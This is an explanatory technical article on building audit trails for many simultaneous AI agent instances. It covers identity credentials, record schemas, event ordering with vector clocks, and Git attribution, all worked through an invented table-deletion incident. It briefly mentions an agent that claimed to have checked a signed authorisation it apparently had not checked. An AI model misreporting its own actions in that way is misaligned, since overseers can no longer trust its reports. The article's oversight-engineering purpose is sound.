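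Most of the burden is in running the identity server and the token service, since instances cannot get new credentials if these fail. Some older databases also accept only a password. A team can put a gateway in front of such a database to check C1's token, log the delegation chain and then connect with the shared password. The database's own log will still show only the shared account. Credentials that expire quickly still need emergency cancellation, because an instance can delete a lot in five minutes.

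C1's certificate expires automatically and may be gone by 15:04, but an inquiry may begin months later. The platform therefore has to keep the registration, the public key and the record of issue for as long as it keeps records of the actions they identify. Otherwise an auditor may find a valid signature but be unable to tell whose it was.

A harness stamp may be enough for a small system whose instances can only read public information. Separate credentials are easiest to justify where an instance can delete data, spend money or change what other instances rely on.

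### What standards bodies have published in 2026

The standards bodies largely agree on the direction, but none has published a finished standard for identifying one instance of an agent.

NIST has described the problem most fully. In a February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's conference listing for a NIST talk. In a later blog post that draws on those comments, NIST argues more firmly that shared credentials create gaps in accountability and that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system operating them. It adds that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials.

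NIST's planned practical guide is still some way off. By mid-November, its cybersecurity centre had not yet published a project description. It had released a summary of the comments and was still inviting more, according to the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".)

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in to websites, told NIST in March that most deployments had no clear chain of accountability. It recommended building on workload identity and on transaction tokens, which carry details of a request from one service to the next. The foundation's Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group lists two open questions directly relevant to C1: how an agent should assert its identity to an outside server, and what a token passed between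 agents should contain. The group only studies such questions and leaves others to write the protocols.

The most detailed proposals are drafts submitted to the IETF. Anyone may submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. The June draft by Prasad and colleagues defines six ways to carry a delegation chain, including some that disclose only part of it. It expires on 17 December. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors and to mark each one's type, such as AI agent. That draft was due to expire on 1 November.

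Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, due to expire on 19 November, still needs work because its text and sample token are inconsistent. The text makes a human user the subject of every token issued for a run, but the sample token makes the agent the subject and lists the user in a separate audit claim. If one company followed the text and another followed the sample, a search for tokens with a particular user as the subject would find the actions of that user's agents at the first company and miss them at the second.

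A team building a system now can use SPIFFE and RFC 8693 unchanged. It should document which claim holds the user, which holds the acting instance and which ones it added itself, such as `run` and `restart`, so that it can translate old records if a later standard arranges the claims differently.

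## Choosing what each record contains and checking that it is enough

An instance identifier and a sound author stamp establish that C1 deleted the table, but not what C1 had read, which rule allowed the deletion or whether anyone approved it. An investigator can find those answers only if someone chose the right fields before the incident, and the safest way to choose them is to start from the questions an investigator would ask.

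### From questions to fields

| Question | Fields | Why a simpler record falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Which instance acted, and what started it? | Instance, restart number, parent, run | An agent's name covers every copy |
| On whose authority? | User, delegation chain, permissions | A credential shows what C1 could do, not for whom |
| What did it try to do? | Action, full arguments | "Delete a table" doesn't identify the table |
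| What did it read or change? | Resource and version | Someone may have rewritten the shared note since |
| Did a rule permit it? | Rule, rule version, decision | The rule may have changed since |
| Did a person approve it? | Approver, time and exact call, or an explicit "none" | A blank could mean no approval or no record of one |
| What software was running? | Model version, configuration fingerprint | Other instances with the same settings may share a fault |
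| What happened? | Result, and which system reported it | A request to delete is not a deletion |

Nian and colleagues require such a full record only for actions that a rule might cover, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. They leave out the model's internal states.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests a shorter list: the time, a trace ID, an agent ID, a session ID, the type of operation, the rationale for the decision and the outcome. These fields make logs easy to search, but an investigator who had only these fields could learn that an agent had deleted a table without learning which table.

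### Recording the intent and the outcome separately

The harness should write an intent entry before a tool call runs and an outcome entry after it ends. If it wrote a single entry at the end and crashed during the call, the table could be gone with no entry for C1's request. With two entries, an investigator who finds an intent without a matching outcome knows which call to look up in the database's own log.

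Failed calls belong in the audit trail because they can still have effects. Suppose C1's first request had timed out just after the database deleted the table. C1 would have tried again, and the database would have returned an error because the table no longer existed. A log of only successful calls would omit the deletion, and a log that kept only the last attempt would show a failure.

Refused calls belong in the audit trail too, because without them a successful retry looks routine, as in the earlier example of the blocked email. But a refusal doesn't prove bad behaviour. In tests of Aegis, the interception tool mentioned earlier, Nian and colleagues report false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Ordinary successes also belong in the trail, and AWS warns that logging only errors makes the full sequence harder to reconstruct.

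*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format with separate, linked records for a call and its response. Each record has one of five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated to a higher authority. However, the sample records don't really separate intent from outcome. One call's record contains the call's outcome and its duration of 145 milliseconds, which could have been recorded only after the call ended. An intent entry should contain only information available to the harness before the call.

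Checking and recording every call before it runs need not slow an agent much. Aegis checks each call against policy and produces a signed record, which Nian and colleagues report added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. A typical model response takes 1 to 30 seconds.

### The record of C1's deletion

With these fields, the two entries for the deletion would look like this, again with short values in place of real ones:

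```
{
  "entry": "intent",
  "time": "14:06",
  "instance": "C1",
  "restart": 0,
  "parent": "C",
  "run": "R7",
  "call": 2,
  "retry_of": null,
  "user": "maria",
  "passed_through": ["C"],
  "permissions": ["tables.read", "tables.delete"],
  "model": "m4",
  "configuration": "f83a",
  "action": "delete_table",
  "arguments": { "table": "orders_archive" },
  "target_version": 212,
  "read": [ { "resource": "shared_note", "version": 1 } ],
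  "policy": {
    "rule": "delete-needs-permission",
    "version": 3,
    "decision": "allow"
  },
  "approval": "none"
}
{
  "entry": "outcome",
  "time": "14:06",
  "instance": "C1",
  "restart": 0,
  "call": 2,
  "result": "success",
  "reported_by": "orders-database"
}
```

This was C1's second call, after the one that read the note. In a longer run the `read` list would become unwieldy, so the harness could point to the earlier records instead. The list may also leave out some of what an instance has read. If C1 runs a script that opens ten files, the harness can record only the command, and the names of the files have to come from the file system.

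Removing a field shows what it was for. Without `instance`, the investigator could still work out that C1 was responsible, but only because `parent` is C and C started just one subagent. If C had started ten, the record would fit any of them.

Without `read`, the record would still show that C1 deleted the table with valid permission, but nothing in it would lead an investigator to B's note. The investigator might blame C's instructions and rewrite them, leaving the note to mislead the next instance.

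Without the `approval` field, nobody could tell whether a person had agreed to the deletion. The `policy` field doesn't show this, because the rule it names checked only that C1 had permission to delete tables.

### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose Maria's company also has a rule that an instance may delete a table only after a person has approved that deletion. A program that checks the records against this rule can answer that the run complied, that it violated the rule, or that the records don't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues write the third answer as ⊥ and prove a proposition about when it occurs.

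The records that could help decide the rule here are those of the deletion and any approval. If a field needed for the decision is missing from all of these records, the rule cannot be decided and the answer is ⊥.

The proof follows from what it means to decide a rule. The checker needs every required field to appear somewhere in the relevant records:

*F* ⊆ *R*(*s*₁) ∪ *R*(*s*₂) ∪ …

A field missing from every set on the right is also missing from their union, so the condition fails. Logging more events doesn't help if every new record lacks the same field. Even 2.7 million records are not enough to check this rule if none of them has a field for approvals.

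The proposition is stricter than ordinary reasoning because it treats the list of required fields as fixed, even though some runs can be judged without all of them. A run with no deletions complies with the approval rule even if the log has no approval field. If the rule also banned deletions at night, a deletion at 03:00 would violate it whether or not it was approved. A team should therefore work out the required fields from the hardest case it expects to check.

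Even if the combined records contain every field, the approver's name might belong to a different deletion. An approval should identify the exact call and its arguments, so that permission to delete `orders_test` cannot be mistaken for permission to delete `orders_archive`.

The result applies only to rules that a program can check. Checking a rule such as "Do not delete data that someone still needs" takes judgement, so it cannot be automated, whatever fields the records contain.

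A team should compare its rules with its schema before deployment, because an unrecorded field that left no other trace can't be recovered later. For each rule, the team can list the required fields and mark any that the schema lacks. Nian and colleagues summarise the result as the share of rules that can be decided from the records.

### Measuring what the records capture

A schema can include every necessary field while the software still skips some events or leaves fields blank. Nian and colleagues define several measures for finding such gaps, including these four:

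- *Action coverage* is the share of policy-relevant steps that appear in the records at all.
- *Record fidelity* is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct a step's outside effect that the records preserve, averaged over the steps that appear.
- *Lifecycle coverage* is the share of phases that the records reveal. A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps of one kind, such as a delegation or a retry.
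- *Attribution completeness* is the share of policy-relevant steps for which the records give the whole chain, from the instance that acted back to the person who began the work.

Suppose, for example, that the harness logs file writes and subagent starts, along with the instance and user responsible for each, but doesn't log reads, resets or database calls. The database still logs deletions under `agent_svc`. Suppose also that reconstructing a step requires four fields: time, action, arguments and result.

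| Step | Fields preserved | Chain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02: B writes the note | 2 of 4 (time, action) | B, Maria: complete |
| 14:04: C starts C1 | 3 of 4 (time, action, arguments) | C, Maria: complete |
| 14:05: C1 reads the note | None | None of C1, C, Maria |
| 14:06: C1 deletes the table | 3 of 4 (time, action, arguments) | None of C1, C, Maria |

The records include three of the four steps, so action coverage is 3/4, or 75%. Record fidelity is the average over those three steps:

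(2/4 + 3/4 + 3/4) / 3 = 2/3, or about 67%.

Lifecycle coverage is 3/5, or 60%. The five phases are the four steps in the table plus B's reset, and the records show all of them except the reset and the reading of the note. Attribution completeness is 2/4, or 50%, because the shared account hides the whole chain behind the deletion.

Logging every tool call and reset with the fields in the worked record would raise all four measures to 100%, but that wouldn't guarantee a useful audit trail. No one approved the deletion, so the log wouldn't be missing an approval step. A log with no approval field could therefore score 100% and still leave auditors unable to tell whether the approval rule was followed.

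A complete chain could also leave out B. The chain for the deletion runs from C1 through C to Maria, but the mistaken idea came from B. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that joint behaviour calls for a network of influences instead of a chain, though they give no formula for scoring one. Here, the `read` field supplies the link to B.

Simultaneous instances also complicate lifecycle coverage, because its definition assumes a single sequence of steps. If A wrote a file while C1 was partway through reading several notes, C1's reading would count as two phases instead of one. Calculating the measure separately for each instance makes more sense.

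All four measures require knowing what happened, including the steps that nobody recorded. A team can run a scripted test, in which it knows every step, and compare the script with the log. The individual gaps matter as well as the percentages, because 99.9% coverage of 10,000 actions still leaves ten unrecorded, and one of them could be the deletion. Nian and colleagues don't say how high the scores should be, and they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system.

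### What existing formats record about instances

Several published formats cover parts of this schema. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes how to record a tool call. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) builds on W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. Sharif's format is designed for agents, while *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses on how organisations develop, approve and deploy models.

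| Format | Closest thing to an instance | Link to the parent | Content of a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Conversation ID | Enclosing spans | Optional, off by default |
| *PROV-AGENT* | PROV "agent", if defined as one instance | PROV's "acted on behalf of" relation | Linked to prompts, responses and decisions |
| Sharif | Session ID | Delegation record in the parent's session | Fingerprints only |
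| Ojewale and colleagues | Actor | No dedicated field | Free-form details |

OpenTelemetry's listed fields for a tool call include the tool's name and a call ID but no agent identifier, so an investigator has to find the agent through the enclosing spans. OpenTelemetry makes arguments and results optional because they may be sensitive. Defaults vary between agent frameworks. Of two that Cloudflare supports, Think stores arguments and results only if a developer turns this on, while Flue stores them by default but lets a developer turn this off. Cloudflare also warns that its traces are not a complete record and may cut off long arguments or results. OpenTelemetry's field definitions had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

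W3C PROV is the best fit for the path from B's note to the deletion. It represents things, activities and agents as points in a network, joined by relations such as "used" and "was generated by". B's writing generated version 1 of the note, and C1's later activity used it. *PROV-AGENT* extends this approach to agents' prompts, responses and decisions, partly because one agent's error can spread when its output becomes another's input. But under PROV the implementer decides what counts as an agent, so a valid network could still merge all four instances into a single point called "coding-agent".

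Sharif defines the agent ID as the identifier of an instance, but the example, `urn:agent:payment-bot.acme.example`, looks more like the name of a deployment. The session ID is more useful because each parallel path must have its own. The parent's delegation record must refer to the new session, but the list of delegation fields includes no field for that reference. The format also has no event type for a reset or a copied context.

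Sharif protects privacy by keeping only fingerprints of arguments in the audit record. An investigator who suspected that C1 had deleted `orders_archive` could compute the fingerprint for that deletion and compare it with the recorded one, but couldn't read the table's name from the record. Anyone who needs the original text has to keep it in a separate system. Sharif's Internet-Draft, like those on delegation discussed earlier, is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. The March version was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

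The format proposed by Ojewale and colleagues has core fields for the model, dataset and deployment, but none for an instance or a run. An organisation could add them, because the format allows extra required fields for particular settings. It is strongest at recording human decisions. Each approval has an owner, a rationale, a scope and any conditions, and exceptions to the usual controls get their own records. This could show who agreed to let configuration `f83a` delete tables, which C1's own records would not.

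None of the four provides the whole schema. A team could use OpenTelemetry's field names where they fit, add the instance, authority and approval fields, and keep a separate trail of approvals for each configuration. It should send the audit records through their own channel, so that settings meant to limit the cost of a debugging dashboard don't drop or shorten them.

### Recording the model's stated reasoning

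Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can help an investigator choose between explanations that fit the same actions. Before deleting the table, C1 might have written that the shared note described it as unused, or that C's prompt told it to clear out old tables. The tool call would be identical either way, but Maria's company would need to fix the note in the first case and the prompt in the second.

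An instance's stated reasoning is still only evidence of why it acted. The model generates it like any other text, and it may omit something that influenced the action or include a justification that had no effect. Ojewale and colleagues similarly point out that audit trails in general establish the order of events without showing that one caused another. Even if C1 read the note, mentioned it and then deleted the table, the prompt might have led it to delete the table without the note.

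Some statements in the reasoning are easy to check against the recorded calls. If C1 wrote that it had confirmed no one had queried the table for a month, the records should contain a call that checked this. If they don't, the statement is probably false. The July incident shows why this comparison is worth making, because an agent claimed to have acted on signed authorisation but apparently hadn't checked the signature.

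A statement about motive is harder to check, but the company can test it indirectly. It could restore C1's context in an isolated environment with a copy of the database, then run many copies of C1 with the note and many without it. If the copies deleted the table about equally often either way, the note probably mattered little. If they deleted it only with the note, C1's explanation would be much more credible. The test shows how instances in C1's position tend to behave, so it can't establish why C1 deleted the table in the original run. It also requires C1's full context, which is a good reason to save more than the reasoning.

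The schema should label this text "stated reasoning" rather than the "reason" for the action. It should also show whether the text is complete, since some model providers return only a summary. Sharif includes optional fields for a confidence score and for the number of alternatives the agent considered, and a sample record gives a confidence of 0.97. If the model generated that figure, it is model output, like the stated reasoning, rather than a measurement.

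Sharif's format stores only a fingerprint of the reasoning. The fingerprint can confirm that a text produced later is the original, but only if someone kept the text. AWS warns that reasoning can contain personal information or credentials, so keeping it also carries risks. The harness can store the text separately under tighter access and link it to the call, so most people who need to know what C1 did don't have to open it.

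## Putting the actions of simultaneous instances in order

The record of C1's deletion shows what C1 had read and what it did next. To see how C1's actions relate to those of the other instances, an investigator has to merge all their records into one sequence. Sorting the records by time can give the wrong order when they come from different machines.

### How a wrong clock misleads

Suppose that A also used the table. It successfully read `orders_archive` at 14:05:30, half a minute before C1 deleted it. But A runs on a machine whose clock is 90 seconds fast, so its harness stamps the read 14:07:00. In the sorted log, A appears to read the table a minute after C1 deleted it. An investigator might conclude that someone had restored the table, or that A's record was false.

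Computer clocks drift because the quartz crystals that drive them are imperfect. Computers correct the drift by checking a time server, but *Logical clocks* (Kryzanowski, 2021) explains that two computers will probably still report slightly different times at the same moment. Drift builds up slowly, so an error of 90 seconds usually means that someone set the clock wrongly or that synchronisation failed some time ago.

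A clock error can also make a compliant run look like a violation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, notes that a policy decision may appear in the log after the action that depended on it. If the clock on the machine that stored approvals were as far ahead as A's, it would stamp a 14:05 approval 14:06:30, and the approval would seem to have come after the deletion.

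The same paper suggests treating a timestamp *t* as an interval from *t* − ε to *t* + ε, where ε is the largest likely error. If one event's interval ends before another's begins, the first event happened first. If the intervals overlap, other evidence is needed to determine the order. With an ε of two minutes, A's read falls between 14:05 and 14:09, which overlaps the deletion. But if nobody had noticed the fault, the platform would probably use an ε of a second or less, and the interval would exclude the true time. The platform should therefore regularly compare each machine's clock with a reference and log the difference.

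### The order that messages prove

Messages can establish an order even when the clocks are wrong. In a lecture example from UC Irvine, a server sells the last ticket for a flight at 9:15 by its own clock, then tells a second server that the flight is full. The second server logs this when its clock reads 9:10. Going by the timestamps, the sale came five minutes after the flight filled up. But the first server sent the message after the sale, and the second received the message before logging it, so the sale must have come first.

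Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, turned this reasoning into a general definition. Event *a* *happened before* event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in any of these cases:

1. Both belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

A process here is anything whose events form a sequence, such as an instance. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, meaning that no chain connects them, so concurrent events can be hours apart. The notation *a* → *b* means only that *a* could have influenced *b*.

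Lamport also showed how to number events without using the time of day. In his *logical clock*, each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message raises its counter above the attached value if it isn't already higher. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the smaller number.

The reverse doesn't hold, so a lower number doesn't mean that an action happened earlier. In the incident, B's note gets the number 1, C1's reading of it 2 and the deletion 3. A's read of the table gets 1, which seems to put it before the deletion. But if A had made ten calls beforehand, the same read at the same moment would have been number 11.

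A *vector clock* removes this ambiguity by keeping one count for each instance. An instance's own entry counts its actions so far, and the other entries count the actions by each other instance that could have influenced it. When an instance receives a message, it takes the larger of its value and the message's value for each entry, then adds one to its own entry for the new action.

The vectors below list the counts for A, B, C and C1, in that order. The note counts as a message from B to anyone who reads it. For simplicity, the orchestrator has no entry, and receiving a starting prompt doesn't count as an action.

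| Action | Calculation | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| B writes the note | B's first action | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| C starts C1 | C's first action | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| C1 reads the note | Combine the two vectors above, add one for C1 | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| C1 deletes the table | Add one for C1 | (0, 1, 1, 2) |
| A reads the table | A's first action | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

One event happened before another if none of its entries is larger than the other's matching entry and at least one is smaller. The note, (0, 1, 0, 0), therefore came before the deletion, (0, 1, 1, 2). A's read has a larger first entry than the deletion, but its other three entries are smaller, so these two events are concurrent.

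The agents' messages can't show more than this, because A and C1 never communicated. But both used the same database, which can number the operations it carries out. If A's read is number 5017 and the deletion is 5018, the read came first, whatever A's clock showed. Many databases number changes but not reads. For these databases, the harness can record which version of the table each read returned. A's read returned version 212, the version C1 deleted, so the read must have come before the deletion.

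The platform should keep B's counter outside B's container, so that the count continues from 1 after the reset at 14:03. If the counter were inside the container, the reset would return it to 0, and B's next action would get the same vector as the note.

### Working out what an instance could have known

An instance can act without knowing about an event that has already happened. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with a team of coding agents. One agent, the Committer, may merge a code change only if a testing agent has passed it. The tests pass, and the Committer receives the result. A later check fails, but the Committer merges the change before that report arrives.

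In a log sorted by sending time, the failure report comes before the merge, so the Committer seems to have ignored it. A vector clock shows that the report had not reached the Committer when it merged the code. Bollig added vector clocks to ZipperGen, an open-source framework for coordinating agents, so that an agent's decision can depend on the latest information that has reached it. The Committer also checks which version of the code a test result is for, because a pass for an earlier version doesn't justify merging a new one.

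The same distinction matters for C1. Suppose A had corrected the shared note at 14:05:45 to show that the table was in use. The correction would precede the deletion in time, but C1 had read version 1 at 14:05 and would not have seen version 2. Maria's company would then want instances to reread a note before acting on it, and would have no reason to investigate why C1 disregarded a warning.

### What to record

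Most teams don't need to attach a vector to every message. Software can work out the order afterwards by following the links between records, provided that the platform has kept four things:

- a counter for each instance, which the harness raises at every action
- a trace identifier that accompanies every call
- a version number for every shared resource
- a record of every read as well as every write, with the version involved

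The counter keeps one instance's actions in order even if someone corrects its clock. Turning A's clock back 90 seconds during its run could give later actions earlier timestamps than the actions before them. Lamport's method for synchronising clocks only moves them forward. If an instance makes several calls at once, the counter shows the order in which the harness sent them, which may differ from the order in which they took effect.

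For the trace identifier, a team can use W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard for following one request through many systems. It defines a short header that a program sends with each request:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The first part of the header is the version of the format. The second, the trace-id, is a 16-byte value that stays the same across calls, so it could represent Maria's whole run, `R7`. The third, the parent-id, is an 8-byte value that identifies the particular call, and each system replaces it when it makes its own call. The last part shows whether the caller may have recorded the call. If the database logs this header beside its sequence number, an investigator can match the deletion exactly to C1's request.

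The header links records but doesn't prove who acted, because any caller can write one. W3C warns that attackers could forge colliding trace-ids. The standard also forbids personal information in the header, so Maria's name has to go in the access token. Kuehlewind and Birkholz think the W3C format could be a basis for auditing agents, but say it needs to be extended to cover identity, delegation and permissions.

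A trace of direct calls is not enough to connect B's note with the deletion. The trace is a tree, with the write at the end of B's branch, the read at the end of C1's, and no call between them. Without a record of the read, the deletion's vector would be (0, 0, 1, 2), so the note would appear concurrent with the deletion and the investigator would wrongly rule out any influence from B.

Lamport described the same problem with a telephone call. Someone enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another. The system may give the second request the lower number, because it has no record of the phone call. One of Lamport's remedies is to put the missing information into the system. For instance, the friend can ask for a higher number than the first request's. Records of reads do this for a shared file. If the trail shows that B wrote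 version 1 and C1 read version 1, software can add the fact that B's write came before C1's read.

The version number matters because several instances may write to the same file. *Token Coherence* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents' shared files consistent, has one central authority assign increasing version numbers. That is enough to keep a single file consistent, but the system may need full vector clocks if one file's content depends on another's. In an audit trail, records of what each instance read can show those dependencies, much as Git's commit graph links each version to the ones before it.

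Read records are even more important when the writer and the reader belong to different runs. An instance may follow a mistaken line that another instance wrote in a field guide hours earlier under a different trace-id, so a search for either trace-id would miss the other run.

### Joining the logs of different systems

One action can leave records in several logs that share no identifier. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a quarterly report to the company's finance chief. The chat service, the agent, the email tool and the outside email provider each log the event under a different identifier. Staff have to match the logs by user and approximate time, and a wrong match produces no error message.

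In the invented incident, such a match would give a seriously misleading result. Suppose the database logs reads as well as deletions, but records only the account `agent_svc` and the time. A query matches each database entry to the nearest database call in the harness's log, within one minute:

| Database entry | Nearest call in the harness's log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:30, read | C1's deletion, stamped 14:06 | Wrong: A made the read |
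| 14:06, deletion | C1's deletion, stamped 14:06 | Correct |

The query misses A's read because A's harness stamped the read 14:07, which is 90 seconds off the database's time. C1 had only the note to rely on, but without A's read in the results, C1 seems to have looked at the table's contents and then deleted the table anyway.

Requiring the type of action to match would prevent this error, but A's read would then have no match. A wider window would include the correct match, but also more false candidates. If a database received calls as often as the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort sent messages, about 8.5 a second, a window of one second either way would contain about 17 calls, and a window of 90 seconds either way would contain about 1,500.

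A trace identifier avoids this guesswork only if every system passes it on. The release candidate for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, specifies the names of the trace fields in each message. Without agreed names, as Adrian Cole points out in a proposal for a related protocol, one program might write `traceparent` where another looks for `otel.traceparent`. Older software can also break the trace. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the 1.x versions of the protocol's `mcp` package need patches before a tool server can continue the caller's trace, but the 2.x versions do not.

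A lost identifier can be hard to notice because, under the W3C standard, a system that receives no trace header creates a new trace-id. Its log then contains a valid identifier that doesn't match the one in earlier logs. A team should test for this by sending a request through the whole system and checking that the same trace-id appears in every log.

The blog post recommends creating one identifier when the user makes the request, passing it to every log, and assembling a single record of what the user asked for, what the agent decided and what the tool did. The post recommends writing this record once, when the action finishes, but it is safer to log the intent and the outcome as separate entries, which software can combine later.

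Some outside services will discard the identifier whatever the team does. The harness can then save the service's own identifier, such as the message number an email provider returns, in the outcome entry. If the service returns nothing useful, staff may have to match records by time and content, and they should label each match as an inference. Wijk and colleagues had to go further in the July incident and reconstruct some missing timestamps.

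A company may also deliberately restart a trace before a request leaves its own systems. W3C permits this for privacy, but describes the privacy risks of the trace header as theoretical and asks companies to minimize restarts. Kuehlewind and Birkholz take the risks more seriously, because a continuous trace can reveal to an outside service that a workflow exists, roughly how large it is and how its steps fit together. They note that people already use trace data to profile accounts and to do reconnaissance for attacks. A company that restarts a trace should record the old and new identifiers together.

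### The costs

Vector clocks get large when there are many instances. In *Concerning the size of clocks*, Charron-Bost (1990) proved that a vector clock needs at least *n* entries to detect every case of concurrency among *n* processes. At four bytes per entry, a vector for 10,000 instances would take 40 kilobytes. Attaching one to each of the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's effort would have taken about 108 gigabytes, 400 times as much as the identifier fields proposed earlier. The blog post *Causality Is Expensive (and What To Do About It)* notes that the result doesn't strictly rule out another kind of encoding that is more compact, but that nobody had found one in the following 23 years.

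Leaving out the zeros shortens the vector at first, since most instances never receive information from most others. But on a shared message board, reading one post could add entries for hundreds of instances to the reader's vector. In Bollig's tests, the data attached to each message grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17.0 kilobytes with 32, although this included information for checking conditions as well as the vector. Processing a received message took about half a millisecond with 32 agents, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

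Storing links avoids most of this overhead, because each record needs only its own number and references to the records or versions it directly depends on. The investigator's software follows the links later, and only for the relevant events. Full vectors are worth sending when an agent must decide based on what has reached it so far, as the Committer does.

Recording reads adds more entries, since agents typically read far more than they write. If 10,000 instances each read 1,000 files, the trail would gain ten million entries, which would cost about $6 at Cloudflare's rate. Reads by scripts are harder to record, since only the file store can log them.

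Teams often keep tracing costs down by *sampling*, or recording only some requests. Sampling is reasonable for measuring performance but unsuitable for an audit trail. If a tracing tool kept one trace in 100 at random, it would have a 99% chance of discarding Maria's entire run. W3C warns that recording only a subset of requests produces broken traces, and its header doesn't solve the problem because the recording flag is only a recommendation to the next system. The separate channel for audit records should therefore record every request.

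## Borrowing from version control, and where the comparison fails

Programmers have long had to combine changes that several people make to the same files at once, and most use Git to do it. Git keeps the saved versions of a project and can show which saved change last touched each line. A team running many instances can use these features to find out which instance wrote what, as long as the work consists of editing files. Git is much less help with actions such as C1's deletion of a database table.

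### What Git records

Git saves work in *commits*. Each commit contains a fingerprint of the project's files at that moment, the fingerprints of its *parents* (the commits it builds on), an author and a committer with a time for each, and a message. Git computes another fingerprint from all of this and uses it as the commit's name, so changing one letter of an old message gives the commit a new name.

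The *author* wrote the change, and the *committer* created the commit. They are usually the same person, but they differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a change that someone else sent by email. The two fields suit a team of agents because one instance may write the code and the orchestrator may add it to the shared project.

| Git feature | What it can show about instances | Main weakness |
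|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the files | The exact version an instance started from or produced | Covers only committed files |
| Parent links | The earlier work an instance built on | Omit anything it read elsewhere |
| Author and committer | Who wrote a change and who added it | Both are free text |
| Branch: a movable name for the latest commit in a line of work | Which instance is working on which version | Anyone with permission can move or delete it |
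| Merge: a commit with two or more parents | Who combined the work, and when | Compares text, not meaning |
| Blame: a command that finds the commit that last changed each line | Which instance wrote a line | Shows only the latest change |
| Signed commit | Which key's holder vouched for the commit | Rewriting the commit removes the signature |

Like messages between instances, parent links establish an order without clocks, because every commit came after the commits its chain of parents leads back to.

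### Finding the instance behind one line

Suppose Maria's job also included changes to `archive.py`, which clears out old orders. Instances A, B and C each edit their own working copy, and the harness puts each instance's identifier in the author field. The orchestrator then merges their work.

| Commit | Parents | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `9f10` | Earlier work | `maria` | Starting version, where `age()` gives an order's age in days |
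| `a7c1` | `9f10` | `A` | Line 10: `age()` now gives the age in hours |
| `b3e9` | `9f10` | `B` | New line 40: delete orders whose age is over 30 |
| `c5d2` | `9f10` | `C` | Line 80: clearer log message |
| `d804` | `a7c1`, `b3e9`, `c5d2` | `orchestrator` | Merge of the three |

The instances changed different parts of the file, so Git merges their work without reporting a conflict. The next day, Maria notices that the program is deleting orders that are little more than a day old. She runs blame, which gives this result for line 40:

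```
b3e9 (B 14:21 40) if age(order) > 30: delete(order)
```

The message of commit `b3e9` ends with *trailers*, lines that pair a name with a value so that software can search them:

```
Delete orders after 30 days

Instance: B
Restart: 1
Run: R7
```

Blame points to the right instance, but B's change was correct when B made it. B's commit, `b3e9`, builds on `9f10`, where `age()` returned days. A's commit is not an ancestor of `b3e9`, so B's working copy did not contain A's change. A's change was also harmless in A's copy, because nothing else there used `age()`. The fault first appears in the merge, `d804`. Git compares text, so it could not detect that 30 days had become 30 hours. Maria should therefore ask why the orchestrator merged the work without testing the result, and the platform should keep test results for merged versions as well as for each instance's branch.

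### How squashing loses the answer

Many teams *squash* work before adding it to the main branch, which means replacing several commits with one that contains all their changes. This keeps the history short and easy to read. If the orchestrator had squashed the three commits, the files would be identical to those in `d804`, but blame would give a different result:

```
e620 (orchestrator 14:30 40) if age(order) > 30: delete(order)
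```

The new commit has only one parent, `9f10`. Maria can no longer see that B wrote the line, or that B had not seen A's change.

The simplest fix is to copy the trailers `Instance: A`, `Instance: B` and `Instance: C` into the squashed commit. This narrows the search to three instances but doesn't show which one wrote line 40, and it would be nearly useless if the commit combined work from 100 instances.

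A better trailer, such as `Source-commit: b3e9`, names the original commit, and the squashed commit includes one for each original. The platform also has to give the originals permanent names, such as `audit/R7/B`, because Git eventually deletes commits that can't be reached from a branch or other name. Maria can then check which original added the line and what that commit was built on.

A third possibility is a *Git note*, a piece of text attached to a commit but stored outside it. The orchestrator could add a note to `e620` that assigns line 40 to B. Adding a note doesn't change the commit's fingerprint, but neither does altering the note later. Git also doesn't copy notes by default when someone copies a repository. Keeping the original commits is safer because they are the evidence that a note would only summarize.

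### What current labels identify

Coding agents often label their work with a co-author trailer. Claude Code has by default added a line such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude`, sometimes with the model's name. The trailer distinguishes an agent's commits from a person's, but A, B and C would all add the same line. Some projects don't want such trailers. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to list AI as a co-author, according to a message on the Linux kernel's mailing list.

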